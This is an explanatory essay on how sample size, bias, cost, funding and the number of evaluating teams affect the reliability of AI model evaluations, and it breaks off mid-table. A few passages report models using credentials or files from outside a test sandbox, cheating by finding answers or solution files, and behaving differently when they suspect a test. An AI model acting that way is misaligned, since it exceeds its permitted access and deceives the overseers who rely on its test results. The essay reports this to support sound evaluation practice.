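# How evaluator funding and team structure affect the reliability of AI evaluations

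## What an AI evaluation claims and how it can be wrong

An AI evaluation tests an AI system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards and supports a stated claim about that system. The claim may be flattering (this model fixes software bugs better than its rivals), worrying (this model could help an amateur build a weapon) or reassuring (this model is safe enough to release). Most evaluations today test large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the simplest kind, a computer asks the model a few hundred questions and counts the right answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers reuse across models.

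*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that buyers mostly cannot check a model's abilities themselves, so they rely on evaluation scores. Investors move money towards high scorers, and regulators, who also cannot observe a model's abilities directly, act on what others publish. European law requires the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, and several leading developers have tied their own release decisions to test results. But evaluations, like other measurements, can be wrong, and how often they are wrong and in whose favour depends partly on funding and team structure.

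### From a question to a published claim

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides an evaluation into three stages: deciding what to measure and which tests to use, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic tested whether its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

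Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators choose tasks that stand in for it. Anthropic used two long virology exercises on planning how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, which it developed with the outside firms SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. It also used a multiple-choice virology test with images, and a task in which the model designs DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies.

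The next step is to run the model, which is difficult because an ordinary Claude model refuses many such requests. A refusal provides some evidence about the model's safeguards but very little about its underlying knowledge. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores from an earlier version without the safeguards. This is an example of elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do, which also includes rewording the prompts, supplying tools and allowing more time to reason.

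Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. For open-ended work, evaluators write a rubric, and often a second language model applies it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells outside evaluators to check such automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

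Next, the evaluator compares the score with a threshold. On the long virology exercises, Anthropic treated any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the multiple-choice test, the threshold was the human expert average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. On the DNA task, even the "low concern" level required success on all ten target pathogens, and the model succeeded on one. Anthropic reported that the model may have the dangerous ability, and it kept the protections it already applied to earlier models.

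A score on a virology exercise falls well short of showing whether an AI system could help amateurs make weapons. In a NIST research blog post, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman say that claims about a system's abilities often do not match what the benchmark measured, and that some evaluators generalize results beyond the test setting without justification.

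### Chance, and the four possible outcomes

A score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80 might fall below the threshold if the evaluation were repeated. The tasks in any evaluation are a sample from the much larger set that the evaluator could have used. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, which is usually what claims are about. A different sample of questions would give a somewhat different score, and so would a second run on the same questions, since models do not always answer the same way twice.

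The human graders in an evaluation are also a sample. Three chemistry experts rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a weapons scenario. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Three other experts might have rated it quite differently.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to treat evaluations as noisy measurements and state their precision. Keller and colleagues still complain of results without error bars.

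Suppose a weapons-knowledge test has 100 questions, and evaluators declare a model dangerous if it gets more than 80 right. Suppose also that model A is harmless and would answer 75% of all such questions correctly in the long run, while model B is dangerous and would answer 85% correctly. By chance alone, A will score above 80 about one time in ten, and B will score 80 or below about as often.

A's lucky score is a false positive, which is a result that supports an untrue claim, in this case that the model is dangerous. B's unlucky score is a false negative, which is a result that fails to support a true claim. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect, so this test has a power of about 89% for model B.

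Evaluators can choose in advance the false positive rate that a single test is designed to allow, often 5%. This is called the significance threshold. (It is an error rate, unlike the 0.80 in Anthropic's test, which is a score.) To keep A's false positives under 5%, the evaluators in the example would have to require at least 83 right answers before calling a model dangerous. A would then reach the cutoff about 4% of the time, but B would fall below it about 24% of the time, reducing power to roughly 76%. When the number of questions is fixed, moving the cutoff to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

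These labels all depend on the claim the evaluators set out to support. If the claim had been that the model is safe enough, every label would be different for the same scores.

| The truth | The score | If the claim is "dangerous" | If the claim is "safe enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | High | True positive | True negative |
| Dangerous | Low | False negative | False positive (false reassurance) |
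| Safe enough | High | False positive (false alarm) | False negative |
| Safe enough | Low | True negative | True positive |

An evaluation can wrongly support the claim that a system is safe enough (false reassurance) or that it is dangerous (a false alarm), and each error is a false positive for the claim it supports. If a model with real weapons ability had an unlucky run on Anthropic's virology exercises and scored 0.78, a biosecurity researcher looking for dangerous models would call the result a false negative. The same score would be a false positive in a release announcement that cited it as evidence of safety.

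The table simplifies by treating "dangerous" and "safe enough" as exact opposites. Anthropic, for example, assumes that Mythos 5.1 has the ability in question but still judges the catastrophic risk low, though not negligible, because of the filters and access controls around the model.

### Who gains from which error

In a drug trial, the maker wants a positive result, and it is clear which result counts as positive. "False positive" has no such fixed meaning in AI evaluations, where the error that helps a developer depends on what is being tested. A developer gains from false reassurance about safety and from an inflated score for ability. For example, it benefits from low marks in weapons virology and high marks in programming. A rival, or a campaign group that wants stricter rules, may gain from a false alarm about the developer's model. Each of these is an interested party, meaning anyone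 who gains from one particular evaluation result. An interested party isn't necessarily cheating, but its interest indicates which mistakes it will be slow to look for.

Evaluators with a stake in the result don't always bias it in their own favor. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model), Anthropic gave the highest score that any of several versions of the model had achieved on each automated weapons test. This practice pushes scores up, which on a test for danger makes false alarms more likely and false reassurance less likely. On a programming benchmark, the same practice would make the product look better, and would be an example of multiple testing (running several tests, any one of which could be reported as a success).

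An evaluator's interests can also influence how it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic used to emphasise whether a given test could "rule in" or "rule out" that a model had crossed a fixed threshold. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, it puts more weight on overall judgement, and it admits that Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling of many of its most concrete tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later model's system card, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. The complaint is fair, because unless the threshold is fixed beforehand, nobody can work out how often a harmless model would cross it or a dangerous one would stay below it.

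Numerical results can also leave a conclusion open to dispute. Anthropic cleared Mythos 5.1 of a separate risk, the automation of research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress due to AI. The outside evaluator METR later estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. Thezvi cites this estimate against Anthropic's decision to clear Mythos 5.2 as well, but notes that it concerns a different internal model of similar strength. Because the estimate is just below 2 but could be as high as 3, people can use it to argue either that the pace had doubled or that it hadn't.

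### Errors that more data does not cure

The mistakes with models A and B were all due to chance error, which can make a score too high or too low and shrinks as the sample grows. With 400 questions instead of 100, and the threshold still at 80%, the probability of each kind of mistake drops below 1%.

Bias pushes results in the same direction every time, so a larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of the wrong quantity. Contamination is a familiar source of bias. If the questions and answers have leaked into a model's training data, the model will score higher than it would on fresh questions, however many of the leaked ones the evaluator asks. To address this, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

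Too little effort in elicitation hides some of a model's ability, while tuning the prompts on the same questions used for the reported score exaggerates it. The International Network ranks this second mistake among the most common and consequential. It recommends tuning on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and keeping the rest untouched for the final run. Models also cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment. Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring on its DNA task may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would not.

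The most awkward bias arises when models notice they are being tested, and running more tests doesn't remove it. The press release for the International AI Safety Report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, warns that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. If the scenarios are treated as independent, the standard error on the 3.1% is under half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain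 the improvement. However, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, another 1,800 scenarios would give the same reassuring figure. Anthropic says the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### Who does the testing

Many of these biases enter through decisions about how hard to test the model, which grader to trust, and when to stop, so it matters who makes those decisions.

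Developers test their own models. They have the fullest access and the most obvious interest in the outcome. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI system and is neither its developer nor part of the developer, a definition that covers some very different arrangements.

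Contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the developer, often for a fee. The agreement can let them test a model before release and without its safeguards, but Dave and colleagues note the conflict of interest when evaluators take money from, or sell services to, the companies they test. Access also varies a lot, though outside evaluators have mostly used the same sort of interface a customer uses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has to a company's systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems at Anthropic in March 2026 and found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitors its AI agents. Embedded assessments so far have been short and narrow, with few evaluators.

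Government evaluators answer to the state and can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and attackers. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's government evaluator, the AI Security Institute, counted freedom from conflicts of interest among the benefits of outside testing, including in the choice of which risks to examine. It also thought the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Time was one reason for caution, because the institute planned to start with light automated tests that take a few days and go on to weeks of expert work only if those tests turned up something worrying. A false negative in the light tests would leave a danger undetected, since nobody would order the deeper work.

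Unpaid outside evaluators, such as academics and independent security researchers, test whatever they can access, usually after release. They have no obligations to the developer, but they lack access to the model version without safeguards. Speakers at the 2024 workshop also worried about legal liability and retaliation against people who report flaws.

Whoever organises the testing of a model, whether a company, a ministry or a charitable funder, must decide how many separate teams will test it, how large a budget and sample each team gets, and who pays and selects the teams. Sample size affects chance error most directly, while payment and selection have more to do with bias. The effect of the number of teams is the least intuitive, because an interested party can choose among the results of ten small teams but can only accept or suppress the single result of one large team.

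## How budget and sample size limit a single evaluation

A bigger budget lets an evaluator set a model more tasks, and with more tasks the score depends less on luck. Statisticians measure this luck with the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically lands from the model's true success rate. If a model would succeed at a share p of all the tasks the evaluator might have set, and the evaluator picks n of them independently, then:

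standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a measured success rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For a model that succeeds 25% of the time, the standard error is 9.7 percentage points with 20 tasks, 4.8 with 80 and 2.4 with 320. If every task costs the same, the evaluator pays for 60 extra tasks to halve the error once and another 240 to halve it again.

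### A dangerous model that passes the test

Suppose a model's true success rate on a dangerous kind of task is 25%, and the evaluator counts any score below 20% as safe. With 20 independent tasks, the evaluator wrongly rates the model safe if it succeeds at three or fewer, which happens about 23% of the time. With 200 tasks, the same error occurs only if the model succeeds at 39 or fewer, which happens about 4% of the time.

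| Independent tasks | Standard error (points) | Chance that the dangerous model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 | 23% |
| 50 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 100 | 4.3 | 10% |
| 200 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 400 | 2.2 | under 1% |

The table is somewhat optimistic because its model is five percentage points above the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 22% would pass the 200-task test about 22% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 1,200 tasks to reduce that chance to 4%. The sample size needed therefore depends on the smallest excess over the threshold that matters.

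Evaluators can also report a range instead of a pass or fail. The standard 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the observed score used in place of p to calculate the standard error. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the averages of large samples follow a bell curve, and 20 tasks is a small sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with known true success rates, and counted how often such intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

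The formula is least reliable when the observed success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 20 dangerous tasks, the estimated standard error is zero, so the evaluator would report a 0% success rate with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 16% for the same result. Free software already includes it, so switching costs nothing.

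### When 200 attempts are worth 20

The n in the formula counts independent tasks, while evaluators often advertise the number of attempts, which can be much larger.

Repeated runs of the same task are one reason. Imagine that the model in the example always solves certain tasks and never solves the others. Ten runs on each of 20 tasks would make 200 attempts but give exactly the same score as one run on each, so the model would still pass 23% of the time. Real models come close to this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent (a model that works through many steps using tools) built on GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success rates in the mixed third were spread evenly between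 0% and 100%, six runs of one task would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent tasks.

Related tasks also reduce the effective sample size. Benchmark builders often write many variants of one problem, or take many tasks from one software project, and a model that can do one of them can probably do the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks from each source. The correlation ρ is 0 if tasks from one source are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the model always gets all the tasks from a source right or all of them wrong.

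Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how the number of source questions affects the reliability of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school maths questions into templates and fills in each template many times. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded a small maths model's score on each set. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true value only 51% of the time.

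Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which means the 100 problems from ten templates give only as much precision as about 13 independent ones. With the same ρ, 200 dangerous tasks written as ten variants each of 20 templates would be equivalent to about 26. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 code repositories, ρ was much lower, at about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much precision as about 26 tasks picked at random. Evaluators can often estimate this loss of precision in advance at no cost, because the public results of ten earlier systems predicted it to within a few per cent for a typical new system.

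Automatic graders can also introduce errors that repetition doesn't average out. If a grader rejects a correct but unusual solution, it will probably reject it on every run. Suppose the grader in the example misses a fifth of the model's real successes and never accepts a failure. The model's 25% success rate then appears to be 20%, exactly at the threshold. The model passes 41% of the time with 20 tasks and 47% of the time with 200, and its chance of passing approaches 50% as the sample grows.

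### How much a score moves between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and two randomness settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run.

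Turning off the randomness did not make the results more consistent. At "temperature 0" a model should always choose its likeliest next word, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences that grow as the run continues. In one case, two runs of the same model reasoned identically for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one searched a specific file for the relevant code while the other searched a whole directory. The first run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the task.

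A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to detect a real improvement with 80% power at the 5% significance threshold. Detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36, consistent with the square-root rule. These figures apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark, because repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

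*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation from the choice of tasks data noise and the variation between runs prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total variance. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run, so about 1.5 points must come from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs would reduce the total to 1.6 points, but no number of runs would reduce it below 1.5.

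When testing whether one model beats another, an evaluator can reduce data noise at little cost by giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question. Much of the noise cancels out because a hard question is usually hard for both models. This method doesn't work when the evaluator is testing a single model against a fixed safety threshold, so the result still depends on which questions happened to be drawn.

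### What the money buys

Short agent tasks are fairly cheap to run. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) paid about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or just under $2 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 in model provider fees to run one agent through eight of these benchmarks.

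Repeated runs and longer tasks quickly raise the cost of an evaluation. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of a single pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and of one through a related benchmark with longer tasks at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Even at $300 a pass, running two agents 36 times each, as needed to detect a one-point difference, would cost more than $20,000.

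Some tests cost far more per attempt. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Two seemed to make progress, but their gains turned out to be random noise. At $10,000 per run, the 20 attempts in the example above would cost $200,000, and the 200 attempts would cost $2 million.

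Human labour is often the most expensive part of an evaluation. Law students and experienced attorneys labelled the 510 contracts in CUAD, a legal benchmark. According to Bowyer and colleagues, this cost an estimated $2 million, which is nearly $4,000 a contract. Redwood Research found that, on the longest tasks models can complete about half the time, a successful model run costs roughly 3% of what a human would charge. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in its speed-up experiment, a person would charge $1,500 for each completion of a ten-hour task, compared with about $45 for a successful model run.

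An evaluator also needs staff time to manage the runs. METR's standard evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because staff must adapt the scaffold to the model on a separate set of tasks, then restart broken runs and check by hand for cheating.

Each kind of spending reduces a different error:

| Spending | What it reduces | What it leaves alone |
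|---|---|---|
| More independent tasks | Luck in the choice of tasks, and run-to-run noise as well | Any bias that all the tasks share |
| More runs of the same tasks | Run-to-run noise | Luck in the choice of tasks |
| Human baselines (people doing the same tasks) | Doubt about what a score means in human terms | Noise in the model's own score |
| Checking the grader | Wrongly marked answers | Luck of either kind |
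| Better elicitation | Ability that the test fails to bring out | Luck of either kind |

Only the first two rows compete on the same terms, and survey statistics has a standard answer for dividing money between them. The best number of runs per task is the square root of (cost of a new task ÷ cost of a run) × (run-to-run variance ÷ variance between tasks). If a new task costs 64 times as much as a run and the two variances are equal, the answer is eight runs per task. If the tasks already exist, extra runs are a poor buy, and one run on each of 500 tasks beats five runs on each of 100. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) went to the opposite extreme, with 52 runs of a single coding task for each pairing it tested, a design that says a great deal about that task and very little about any other. (Dividing the budget among several teams is a separate problem, because it matters who then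 reports the results.)

### Long tasks and wide error bars

METR's best-known measurement shows how a shortage of good tasks makes estimates imprecise. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model should complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In a January 2026 note, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

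Later that month METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval was wide again for Opus 4.6, which came out in February with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the shortage of very long tasks and to the model having nearly exhausted the test. When a model solves almost every task, there are few failures to show where its ability ends. By May 2026 METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

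With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result substantially. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons using only tasks it had kept private. Most models' results changed by 5–10%, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because the private set leaves out five research-engineering tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. METR took this as a sign of how noisy a small sample is. That seems right, but both choices of tasks were defensible, and they gave estimates nearly five hours apart.

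METR's analysis can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. METR fits a smooth curve to each model's successes and failures, and failures on easy tasks strongly affect the curve. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine.

Human times add their own uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the enlarged collection had measured human times. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this noise might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. More model runs would not reduce this uncertainty, so METR would have to pay more experts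 to spend days on the tasks.

This limits what others can conclude from METR's well-known chart of rising time horizons. An outside reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, finds that the data are insufficient to distinguish between rival patterns of growth. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

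### When a larger sample makes things worse

Suppose the evaluator in the first example elicits the model's abilities poorly. The model could succeed at 25% of the dangerous tasks, but with clumsy prompts and too little time it manages only 15%. With 20 tasks, it passes as safe about 65% of the time. With 200 tasks, it passes about 97% of the time. The larger evaluation costs ten times as much, yet it is almost certain to give false reassurance, and with narrower error bars. A few days of work on better prompts and tools would have helped more than any number of extra tasks.

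A test can also accurately measure a real ability that isn't the one the claim is about. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, because such tasks are fair to people and machines and cheap to grade. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that much real work depends on other people and changing goals, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well.

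Companies have begun to publish figures on real work, and these show lower performance than benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Opus 4.6, an older model from another company, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. It estimates that agents handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks and tools, and about nine minutes inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

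Those multiples probably exaggerate the gap. The benchmark horizons in the comparison are projections from a general index of model ability, and the two sides of the comparison also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while an insider who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. But correcting for a full factor of ten would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. Adding 1,000 more tidy, automatically scored tasks would give METR a very precise horizon for tidy tasks, but it would barely improve predictions of how much research AI can take over.

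In its November update, METR spent money on a different kind of task as well as on longer ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models must design AI evaluations in one of the new tasks, and METR's own researchers score the designs. They judged none of them useful. Expert judges make each attempt at such a task more expensive, so an evaluator on a fixed budget must accept fewer attempts and wider error bars if it wants tasks closer to the work it is trying to measure.

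## How the number of teams changes what a result means

In all the examples so far, a single evaluator ran each test. More evaluators bring more evidence, which should make conclusions more reliable. But a report that at least one team got a positive result is weaker evidence when many teams have tried. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) made a broader claim about medical research, that the more teams work on a question, the less likely their findings are to be true. The arithmetic behind his claim is sound, but it supports only the narrower conclusion about hearing of at least one positive result.

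### What one team's positive result is worth

Evaluators can work out in advance how often a test would flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Readers have the result and want to know how likely it is to be true. For positive results, this is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are true. It depends on the test's error rates and on how common true claims are among those tested.

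Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and one team tests all 100 for it with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. On average, the team flags 16 of the 20 dangerous models and four of the 80 harmless ones. Sixteen of its 20 positive results are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 80%.

Ioannidis gives the general formula:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

R is the ratio of true claims to false ones among those tested, here 20/80 or 0.25. The significance threshold α is the chance that a test supports a false claim (0.05), and β is the chance that it misses a true one (0.2), so 1 − β is the power. For every false claim tested, there are on average (1 − β)R true positives and α false positives. Dividing the true positives by all positives gives the formula.

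The PPV can be low even when the test is good. If only two of the 100 models were dangerous, the same team would flag on average 1.6 dangerous models and 4.9 harmless ones, for a PPV of about 25%. Nobody knows the real R for dangerous AI abilities, so the R of 0.25 in this example is only an illustration.

The formula also treats all positive results alike, whether they barely cross the threshold or far exceed it. *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) calculates the difference this makes using the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the claim is false. With 80% power and a claim that starts with a 20% chance of being true, as in the example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 raises that chance to only 40%, while a p-value of 0.001 raises it to 96%. The formula's result of 80% is an average over all results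 that cross the threshold, so a reader who has the actual score should use it.

Real abilities also come in degrees, while the formula treats each claim as either true or false. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated experiments with effects of many sizes and counted an effect as real if it exceeded a minimum size of interest. In one scenario, with 80% power, a little bias and even odds that a claim is true, the PPV was 85% under the true-or-false model but 76% when effect sizes followed a single bell curve centred on zero. The PPV fell because many effects on that curve lie just below the minimum, and a powerful test often counts them as positive. A powerful evaluation may likewise report that an AI model has reached a danger threshold when it falls slightly short.

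### One positive result among ten

Now suppose ten teams test each model, and each team draws its own tasks. If each team correctly clears a harmless model 95% of the time, all ten clear it 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so there is a 40% chance that at least one team raises a false alarm. In general, if each of n independent tests of a false claim has a false positive rate of α, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.05 and 15 tests, that chance is 54%, as Lazic (2021) notes in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*.

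The chance that all n teams miss a dangerous model is βⁿ, which for ten teams is about one in ten million. A dangerous model will therefore almost certainly get at least one flag, but so will 40% of the harmless ones. If a reader knows only that at least one team got a positive result, the probability that the claim is true is:

R(1 − βⁿ) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − Rβⁿ)

With the same values as before, this falls from 80% for one team to 38% for ten.

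| Teams testing each model | Chance that a harmless model gets at least one flag | Chance that a model with at least one flag is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 | 10% | 71% |
| 5 | 23% | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% |
| 20 | 64% | 28% |

With enough teams, every model would have at least one flag, so a flag would not help the reader identify dangerous models. The last column would then drop to 20%, the share of dangerous models before any testing.

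Ioannidis illustrates this with genetics. Suppose researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, about ten of the links are real, and each study has 60% power. A positive result from a single study raises a variant's chance of being a true cause from one in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run such studies and the reader hears only that at least one was positive, the formula gives about 2.5 in 10,000. (The essay prints 1.5, apparently because it used one team's power where the formula requires that of all ten.)

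Having more teams also makes it more likely that at least one will wrongly find a model "safe enough". A model that succeeds on 25% of dangerous tasks had about a 23% chance of wrongly passing the earlier 20-task test. If ten teams each ran that test with their own tasks, the chance that at least one would pass the model would be about 92%, and an interested party could then publicise only that result.

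### Counting results or counting models

Goodman and Greenland objected that Ioannidis's formula does not describe what he said it did. They argued that the number of teams working in a field does not change how trustworthy a positive result from any one study is.

Suppose ten teams each test all 100 models, for a total of 1,000 tests. The 200 tests on the 20 dangerous models produce 160 positive results, and the 800 tests on the 80 harmless models produce 40. So 160 of the 200 positive results are true, which is 80%, the same as with one team. However, the 40 false positives are spread over about 32 harmless models, while the 160 true positives all fall on the same 20 dangerous ones. Of the 52 models with at least one positive result, only 20 (38%) are dangerous.

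Of the positive results, 80% are for dangerous models, but only 38% of the models with at least one positive result are dangerous. If a reader picks one team in advance and later learns that it flagged a model, the chance that the model is dangerous is 80%, no matter how many other teams tested it. If the reader knows only that, in Goodman and Greenland's words, "one or more were positive", the chance is 38%.

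Ioannidis (2007) replied that his figures were "not erroneous", because he had defined them as the probability that at least one study claims a finding. He added that secretive, competing teams may highlight only their positive results, but that many teams make real progress when they share and combine all their data.

The 38% describes published findings if only the first team to reach significance publishes, which is how Arias-Castro (2016), in *Noisy Hypotheses in the Age of Discovery Science*, reads the original model. Under that rule, the 1,000 tests would lead to 52 publications, one per flagged model, and 32 of them would be wrong. If every team published everything, 80% of the positive results would be true. Goodman and Greenland are right that the mathematics doesn't make individual results less trustworthy, though Ioannidis's original wording could be read as saying it does. But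 Ioannidis's concern is reasonable in fields where teams race to be first, because readers there may see one positive result and none of the negative ones.

Ten teams produce far more information than one, but a reader who learns only that at least one team flagged a model loses most of it. Suppose all ten teams publish their results, and readers call a model dangerous when at least five teams flag it. This rule would wrongly condemn fewer than one harmless model in 10,000 and miss about 0.6% of dangerous ones. A single team wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and misses 20% of dangerous ones.

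### How many positive results are enough

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to cover replication, meaning that further studies confirm a finding. They write B(p, r, n) for the chance of at least r positive results among n independent studies, when each has a chance p of being positive. This is the standard binomial sum:

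B(p, r, n) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = r to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i studies out of n. If at least r of the n studies are positive, the probability that the claim is true is:

R·B(1 − β, r, n) / (R·B(1 − β, r, n) + B(α, r, n))

When r = 1, this is the same as Ioannidis's formula. A harmless model gets three or more positive results out of ten only 1.2% of the time, while a dangerous one nearly always does. If a model gets three or more, the probability that it is dangerous is 96%.

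"Three or more" is easy to misread because it includes cases where eight or nine teams flag the model, which is what usually happens when the model is dangerous. The answer is very different if exactly three of the ten teams flagged it.

| Positive results among ten | Chance of danger if the reader knows "at least this many" | Chance of danger if the reader knows the exact number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | under 0.001% |
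| 2 | 74% | 0.02% |
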